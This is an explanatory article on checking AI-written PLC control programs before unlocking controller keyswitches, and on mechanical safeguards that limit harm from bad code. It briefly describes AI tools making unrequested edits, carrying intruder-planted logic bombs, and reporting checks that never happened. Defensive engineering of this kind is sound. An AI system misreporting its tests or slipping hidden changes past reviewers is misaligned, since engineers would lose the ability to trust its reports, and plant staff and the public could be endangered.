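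### What can an engineer check before locking the controller?

Most of the checking should happen before anyone turns the key. Simulation and verification can take hours or days, which is too long to leave a controller unlocked. The engineer can work on a copy of the program, then unlock the controller only long enough to load it, confirm that the right version arrived and run a short test.

The simplest check is to compare the new program line by line with the last approved one. This reveals every edit, including any the AI system made without being asked, but a person has to judge whether each one is right. That is manageable for ten changed lines, but the comparison is nearly useless if the AI system has rewritten everything, and a plant's control logic can comprise thousands of diagrams (*Spec2Control*, 2025). A plant should therefore ask for the smallest edit that does the job.

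The engineer also needs an accurate copy of what is in the controller. In a survey of attacks on control logic, Sun, Mera and colleagues found several that gave the engineering workstation false information about the controller's behaviour.

Part of the comparison can be automated. *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach* (2025) describes a method that converts the old and new programs into Petri nets, diagrams of states and the steps between them, and checks whether one contains the other. This could reveal lost behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but the method handles only one graphical PLC language.

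A checksum is a short value computed from the whole program. The strongest kind is a cryptographic hash, because nobody can practically construct a second program with the same hash. If the hash of the program in the controller matches the hash of the reviewed file, nobody swapped or altered the program after the review. A match doesn't show that the reviewed program was correct. If the controller computes the hash itself, the engineer also has to trust its firmware, which an implant like Triton's could alter.

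Tu and colleagues' system uses a hash to tie test results to one exact version of a program. Any edit, however small, voids those results, and the system has to run the checks again. An engineer who makes a last-minute change at the cabinet should follow the same rule.

Simulation runs the program against a model of the plant, so it can reveal errors that are hard to see in the code. Kim and colleagues give the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece. A simulation reveals this error only if it models a slow gripper.

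The simulation can also miss failures if it doesn't record the outputs often enough. Chen and colleagues found that checking only every fifth scan missed 34 of their 157 failures, and checking only the last scan missed 98, because many programs went wrong briefly and then recovered.

Simulation is weakest against deliberate sabotage. If an intruder has taken over the AI tool, the program it writes could contain a logic bomb, malicious code that does nothing until a trigger occurs, such as a certain number of cycles. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) point out in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* that such code passes commissioning tests and short simulations.

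Formal verification can cover cases that nobody thought to simulate. The engineer states a property that must always hold, such as "the heater is never on when the tank is empty", and a model checker searches for any sequence of inputs that violates it. PLCverif, an open-source model checker from the physics laboratory CERN, does this for PLC programs, as Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez describe in *PLCverif* (2022).

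Dantas and colleagues use k-induction. The tool first proves that the property holds for the first k scans after startup, then that whenever it has held for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next one. Together, the two proofs cover every scan, however long the controller runs. If the program can violate the property, the tool gives the engineer a sequence of inputs that causes the violation.

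The method found 149 of 150 logic bombs in one collection of programs, with no false alarms. On a later version of the collection with harder arithmetic, it found only 49%, because the solver ran out of time. The method finds only bombs that violate a stated property or trap the program in an endless loop.

Formal checks often run out of time. When Kim and colleagues ran their adaptation of Agents4PLC, the checks timed out on 69 of 100 tasks. The system verified all the stated properties for 11 tasks, and those programs broke no safety rules in 40 simulated runs. This is encouraging, but those 11 tasks may have been easier.

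Somebody also has to state the right properties. When PLC engineers audited the 117 self-contained tasks that Tu and colleagues used, they found defects in the checking criteria for 43 of them. AI can write the properties too, but it may repeat its own misunderstanding in them. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor confirmed that the receiver had it. The AI system took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for a confirmation that could come only after the release. The AI-written properties contained the same mistake, and the program passed its formal checks but then failed every simulated run.

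Finally, an engineer can compare the controller's behaviour with the intended logic, first on a spare controller and later in the plant. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas from recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs, without needing its program, and treats departures from those formulas as signs of an attack. *Trace2ST* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct the program's text from such recordings. SRLR assumes that the sensor readings are trustworthy and does not cover logic with dozens of branches or complicated states, which probably excludes many interlocks. The recordings must also predate the AI's edit, or the formulas will include any mistake in it.

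### An interlock with one condition reversed

Suppose a pump feeds a pressure vessel. The controller stops the pump if the pressure is too high. It also stops the pump if the pressure sensor fails, unless maintenance staff have switched on a bypass so that they can replace the sensor. The program contains this rule:

Stop = HighPressure OR (SensorFault AND NOT Bypass)

Momentary sensor faults keep stopping the pump, so an engineer asks an AI system to ignore faults shorter than two seconds. The AI system adds the timer correctly but loses the word NOT:

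Stop = HighPressure OR (LongFault AND Bypass)

LongFault becomes true when a sensor fault has lasted two seconds. For faults longer than that, the two versions compare as follows.

| High pressure | Sensor fault | Bypass | Pump under the old rule | Pump under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Off | Runs | Runs |
| No | No | On | Runs | Runs |
| No | Yes | Off | **Stops** | **Runs** |
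| No | Yes | On | **Runs** | **Stops** |
| Yes | Either | Either | Stops | Stops |

The third row describes a dangerous condition. The sensor has failed, nobody has approved a bypass, and the pump keeps running. The high-pressure signal may never come, because it depends on the same sensor. Yet the plant behaves normally until the sensor fails, which could take years.

| Check | Does it catch the error? |
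|---|---|
| Compiling | No, the new rule is valid code |
| Comparison with the last approved program | It shows the changed line, but the reviewer has to notice the missing word |
| Hash of the loaded program against the reviewed file | No, they match |
| Simulation of a normal shift | No |
| Test of all eight input combinations against the old rule | Yes, in two of them |
| Formal check that high pressure always stops the pump | No, this is still true |
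| Formal check that a long fault without a bypass stops the pump | Yes, if the tool can handle the timer |
| Monitoring in the plant | Only after the sensor has failed |

The reviewer could easily miss the error, because the engineer asked for a change to that same line. The combination test is much more reliable here and takes a few minutes. A test that also compared brief faults would show a difference during the first two seconds, but the engineer asked for that difference.

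The timer could hinder formal verification. Tu and colleagues ran verification tools on 174 properties of programs with timers, and every result was inconclusive. An engineer should treat an inconclusive property as unchecked. In this case, the engineer can avoid the problem by leaving out the timer and having the model checker treat LongFault as an input that can be true or false. The tool can then find the error easily, and the engineer can test the timer separately.

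Tests written by an AI system would be less dependable. In a small trial, Chen and colleagues made similar single-point changes to correct programs, such as altering a comparison or a logical connective. The AI-written tests caught the change in 99 of the 135 pairings (73%) in which they had accepted the original program. That figure excludes many sets of tests that were unusable or wrongly rejected the correct program.

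### Will AI lead to more unlocked controllers?

Some evidence suggests that AI makes controller programming faster. Tu and colleagues, who include engineers at the robot maker KUKA, report that development time fell by an average of 45% across several internal projects. Kersting and Benndorf cite a 94–96% reduction in engineering effort for Spec2Control, which turns written requirements into control diagrams. The first figure comes from a company's own project reports, and neither figure measures how often anyone unlocked a controller.

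People will probably change control programs more often if changes take less work, but this is conjecture. Kersting and Benndorf's demonstration plant sorts coloured metal discs, and users can ask the AI system for whatever mixture they want. The system writes a program for the new sequence, and the engineer loads it. In a factory with a protective keyswitch, somebody would have to turn the key for every such order.

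In the earlier exposure model, an intruder who stays for a week has an 11% chance of finding the key open at some point if there are six four-hour sessions a year, and a 64% chance if there is one every week. Staff who have to visit the cabinet every week would also be more tempted to leave the key in REMOTE.

A plant can avoid much of this by collecting the AI system's proposals, testing them together and loading them in a few scheduled sessions. For routine changes, such as a new sequence of discs, the plant can write the program once and store the sequence in variables. Operators can then change the order while a Logix key is in RUN. An intruder could do the same, so the program needs fixed limits on those variables, as in the tank example.

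AI could also reduce the number of sessions if better testing leaves engineers with fewer mistakes to correct. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of key positions before and after a plant adopted these tools.

Evidence about skills is similarly lacking. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) warns that relying too much on language models may weaken human expertise, but it does not measure this effect. If that happens, fewer of the people who turn keys will be able to spot a missing NOT in the logic.

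### Persuading the person with the key

The earlier example was a note with a request to turn the key to REMOTE for a diagnostic test. A request to load a new program could look even more convincing, because it can come with a list of passed tests. No published experiment seems to have measured how often people turn a controller key in response to such a message, so any estimate of the risk would be a guess.

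An AI could persuade an engineer to load its code without deceiving them. In Kersting and Benndorf's example conversation, the assistant reports that the code compiled successfully, and the engineer then loads it. The report is true, but an engineer in a hurry could take it as a reason to trust the program. Kersting and Benndorf say that functional correctness requires more than successful compilation.

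The AI system might also report checks that never happened. Tu and colleagues designed their system to compare each claimed pass with the log of what the tools did, and to mark the check as not done if the log doesn't support the claim. This doesn't guarantee that a program works. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the system with an older model, GPT-4o, six of the 75 programs it accepted failed their independent test.

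A key holder could apply the same principle with a short form. Before releasing the key, they would need a work order from a person they can call, the hash of the program to be loaded, and test records that carry the same hash and come directly from the testing tools. The AI system's summary of the results would not count. A technician who can't read Structured Text could still use the form to refuse an untested program, but it wouldn't help them spot a program that had passed the wrong tests.

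## What protects the plant if the controller is changed anyway?

A changed control program is dangerous only if it can make the equipment do something dangerous. Many plants have protections that run no program, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The valve works the same way whether an intruder, a careless engineer or an AI system's code caused the pressure. The keyswitch on the safety controller can be the final barrier only for hazards that have no protection of this kind.

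Much of a plant's protection is mechanical. The safety system is the last line of defence only among industrial control systems, as Larry O'Brien and Eric Cosman describe it in their article on Triton, *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (Chemical Processing, 2018). In *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (2019), Marszal and McGlone argue that cyberattacks have done so little physical damage to process plants because engineers had already protected the plants against equipment failures, often with types of device that predate computers. This is plausible, but another reason may be that few intruders seem to have tried to cause an explosion.

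### Devices and designs that no command can change

| Device | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Pressure lifts a plug against a spring | A burst vessel or pipe |
| Rupture disc | A thin disc tears at a known pressure | The same, but someone has to replace the disc |
| Mechanical overspeed trip | At a set speed, a spring-held weight on the shaft moves outward and releases the fuel or steam valve | A turbine breaking apart |
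| Check valve | Reverse flow pushes the valve shut | Material flowing back the wrong way |
| Motor overload relay | Excess current opens the motor's circuit | A burnt-out motor |
| Timer relay | A fixed delay keeps a motor off between starts | Damage from rapid starting and stopping |

*Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024), a training case from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a hypothetical attack in which someone switches a water utility's pumps on and off until they break, causing an 18-month outage. Lampe and Wright look for a control that is governed by physics, has no network connection and is visible to staff on the equipment. A cheap timer relay meets these criteria. Buyers need to check the model, though, because some relays and overspeed trips contain processors.

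A plant can also choose equipment that is physically unable to cause the accident or that can withstand it. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* cites an example from the US government's engineering strategy, in which the pipe that feeds lye into drinking water is too narrow to deliver more than twice the normal dose. In *Security PHA Review*, Marszal suggests building an oil pipeline from pipe that can withstand more pressure than its pump can produce.

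These protections also work against variable writes, which controllers often still accept with the key in RUN. In the earlier tank example, a float switch at 90 percent, wired to cut power to a spring-closed inlet valve, would have stopped the filling whatever the setpoint was.

*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) proposes the same kind of backstop for a large battery. The battery's management computer disconnects a module that gets too hot, but an intruder could raise the temperature limit. An added thermostat would disconnect the module at 10 degrees above the computer's proper limit, without using the computer.

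### Finding the hazards that depend on software alone

Hazardous plants already use a process hazard analysis (PHA) to list what can go wrong. A team of engineers works through the plant section by section and asks what could cause problems such as high pressure or low flow, how bad the result would be, and which safeguards would prevent it. US law requires many of these plants to repeat the analysis every five years.

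Marszal and McGlone's Security PHA Review goes back over that list with an intruder in mind:

1. Could someone who controlled the plant's computers cause the initial failure? A control valve closing counts, but a worker opening a hand-cranked valve does not.
2. Could the same person defeat every safeguard? If even one is mechanical, the review moves on to the next hazard.
3. If the intruder could do both, how serious is the result? Ordinary cybersecurity can deal with a nuisance.
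4. If the result is serious, the team adds a safeguard that no computer controls, or sets a security level from 1 to 4 that the control system has to meet.

Some practitioners call this a "spring study" because many of the safeguards that pass step 2 rely on springs. Marszal and McGlone count operators' responses to alarms as hackable, along with any trip (automatic shutdown) in a programmable safety controller. Such a trip would still count as hackable with the controller's key in RUN.

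The method is quick because it reuses work the plant has already done. It also fits the rules for safety systems. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1 added a mandatory security risk assessment, as Cusimano and Gale (2018) explain in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*. According to ISA, the automation society that published Marszal and McGlone's book, its technical report on these assessments looks for hazards whose cause and barriers are all "hackable".

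Marszal goes further in his slides, claiming that "Well designed plants do not need cybersecurity to prevent catastrophic loss of containment". This seems too confident. The review can only check hazards the original team thought of, and such teams usually consider one initial failure at a time, while an intruder can cause several at once. Suppose a relief valve can release 10 tonnes of gas an hour, enough for one feed line with the outlet blocked. If the intruder also opens a second feed line of the same size, 20 tonnes an hour enter the vessel and the pressure keeps rising, even though the review marked the hazard as safe.

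Idaho National Laboratory's cyber-informed engineering is broader. In the process that Lampe and colleagues describe, engineers first define the system's purpose, then list its data and the steps of its automation, work out what happens if someone manipulates each step, and choose protections. This could reveal combinations that a hazard-by-hazard review misses, but it takes much more work, and Lampe and colleagues advise teams to limit the detail.

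Some of the protections Idaho National Laboratory recommends depend on the controller. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a report on the laboratory's database of engineered controls, includes protections at the "algorithmic" level. The fixed limits in the tank's program would presumably qualify, but they still depend on the keyswitch to prevent changes.

### A pressure vessel with and without a relief valve

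In one worked example, Marszal and McGlone consider a vessel that removes liquid from fuel gas. A computer controls the pressure by adjusting a valve on the gas outlet. If that valve closes, the pressure rises towards the supply pressure, and the vessel could rupture and cause a fire or explosion. The plant's hazard analysis lists two safeguards, an alarm for the operators and a relief valve.

An intruder who controls the computer can close the outlet valve, switch off the alarm and freeze the last normal reading on the screen. Roxey, in *Read the Gauge, Not the Screen*, points out that an operator with a blank screen knows to slow down and walk the plant, whereas one with a false reading is confident and wrong. The plant therefore can't rely on the alarm, but it can rely on the relief valve, which isn't connected to any computer.

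Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often a case like this would lead to an accident. It multiplies the frequency of the initial failure by the probability that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course from Marszal's company, Kenexis, assumes that a control loop fails once in ten years and that a spring-loaded relief valve in clean service fails one time in 100. For accidents that could kill one person, the course sets a target of no more than one in 100,000 years.

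Suppose the vessel also has an automatic trip in a safety controller, and the trip fails one time in 100. With the relief valve, ruptures from accidental failures happen 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years, which just meets the target. Without the valve, they happen once in 1,000 years.

The risk calculation changes if an intruder deliberately closes the outlet valve and prevents the operators from seeing what is happening. The table gives the probability that the vessel then ruptures, assuming that the gas supply can burst it and that a keyswitch in RUN prevents changes to the trip.

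| Safety controller's key | With the relief valve | Without the relief valve |
|---|---|---|
| RUN, so the trip still works | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| PROGRAM, and the intruder has deleted the trip | 1 in 100 | Certain |

In this example, turning the key to RUN reduces the risk by a factor of 100, as the relief valve does, but the key's reduction comes from the trip. If the trip failed one time in ten, turning the key to RUN would reduce the risk only tenfold. An analyst who credited both the trip and the key would count the same protection twice.

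The bottom right-hand cell of the table describes the case to look for in a plant. Owners who can't lock every controller at once should start with those that control hazards with no mechanical safeguard.

### Could a keyswitch earn credit of its own?

The Purdue course gives credit only to independent protection layers. Each layer must address the specific hazard, be independent of the initial failure and of the other layers, reduce the risk at least tenfold, and allow the plant to check that it works. According to the course, a layer acts after the initial failure and does not prevent it.

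A keyswitch fails on that last point because it does nothing when the pressure rises. It also offers no protection if the outlet valve breaks.

Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* lists seven attributes that a chemical industry body proposes for every protection layer, including "access security", meaning controls on unauthorised changes. On this view, the key helps the safety controller's trip qualify for credit as a protection layer, rather than counting as a layer itself. A key left in PROGRAM resembles what the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) calls an enabling condition, which makes the initial event possible but is neither a failure nor a protection layer.

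An analyst could therefore multiply by the chance that the key is open, but the earlier exposure estimates, which assumed six four-hour changes a year, show how unstable that number would be.

| Situation | Chance of an open key | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Key always returned on time, intruder tries once at random | 0.27% | 365 |
| Key forgotten after 5% of changes for 90 days, intruder tries once | 7.7% | 13 |
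| Key always returned on time, intruder waits up to 90 days | 77% | 1.3 |
| Key left open for convenience | 100% | 1 |

On paper, the first plant's key outperforms a relief valve, but it gives almost no protection if the intruder waits. A relief valve's performance figure does not depend in this way on how long the intruder is willing to wait.

Risk calculations also lack a sound figure for how often deliberate attacks will happen. Marszal and McGlone consider this frequency impossible to define, so they choose security levels from the consequences alone.

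Whether the keyswitch is independent of the trip depends on the type of switch. If firmware reads the key, the key and the trip share the same processors, and one firmware flaw could defeat both. A hardwired switch avoids that problem. Neither type is independent of the engineer who turns the key. Primatech gives the example of an operator whose error starts an accident and who is also supposed to stop it. The operator's response gets no credit as a safeguard. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who unlocks the controller and loads a faulty program, regardless of who or what wrote it.

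Auditing is easier because a plant can log the key's position, inspect the switch, and try a harmless download with the key in RUN while the process is shut down. Those checks would show that the switch works, but not how often someone leaves it in a position that allows changes.

The Purdue course gives a general rate for human error of once in ten years for a monthly task, or one error in 120 attempts. If staff forgot the key that rarely, and nobody noticed for 90 days, it would be open for about 5.5 days a year, or a respectable 1.5% of the time. But this rate covers only mistakes, and staff leave many keys open on purpose. Idaho National Laboratory ranks procedures as cheap but less effective than removing a hazard or building in a physical control.

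### Where mechanical protection runs out

Mechanical safeguards can't protect against some hazards. Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a reactor in which cool hydrogen keeps a heat-producing reaction under control. If the hydrogen stops, the temperature rises and the reaction speeds up, producing more heat until the metal fails. A relief valve can't prevent this, and a stronger vessel doesn't help because the temperature has no upper limit.

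His solution is to copy the safety controller's trip in analog electronics, which run no program. A second temperature sensor sends a current to a relay. When the current passes a set value, the relay cuts power to the shutdown valve, and the valve closes. However, both trips close the same valve, so the copy does not help if that valve sticks.

The copy also needs a sensor signal that an intruder can't alter. Marszal's separate analog sensor is safer than the version Marszal and McGlone describe, which splits the signal from the existing transmitter. If that is a smart transmitter, a remote change to its range, like the one in the earlier example, would give both trips a false reading. Control Global's *Not solving the right problem* makes the same point about water systems, where controllers with intact programs have acted on false readings.

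Some plants have used instruments instead of relief valves, even for ordinary overpressure. Marszal and McGlone write that US state laws require relief valves on virtually all pressure vessels. But Henry, in *Vessel Overpressure Protection Using System Design*, writes that the main American code for pressure vessels now allows other designs instead, and that refiners and chemical companies have used instruments. His firm, E2G, recommends them where a relief system would be too large, or where the plant would need an expensive upgrade to the flare that burns the released gas. If those instruments send their signals to a programmable controller, the vessel belongs in the right-hand column of the rupture table.

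Mechanical devices need maintenance too. The one-in-100 figure for a relief valve is for a valve that is the right size, handles clean material and is tested regularly. To service a relief valve, staff may have to close it off from the vessel. AIChE (2017) advises removing the possible causes of overpressure first, for example by locking another valve in position. If someone forgets to reconnect the relief valve afterwards, the vessel is unprotected but nothing looks wrong, much as when a key is left in PROGRAM on a Tricon. The battery's thermostat needs a seasonal inspection because its limit has to stay just above the computer's.

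Lampe and Gold (2025) add in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* that engineers often design such controls for one situation, which makes them hard to apply across a large plant. A utility can easily buy one timer relay, but a refinery with hundreds of hazards needs a separate calculation for each.

Devices such as relief valves also do not keep the plant running or restore the operators' control. Marszal and McGlone acknowledge that an intruder who controls a well-protected plant could still shut it down. Control Global's *Water utilities make water, not packets* describes the boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation that followed the 2026 attacks on American water systems.

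Small, slow changes are even harder to stop this way. The narrow lye pipe still allows twice the normal dose. An intruder or a faulty program could make a medicine slightly too weak or wear out a pump a little faster for months without opening a relief valve. The plant has to rely on protecting the program and its variables, and on testing what it produces, to guard against those changes.
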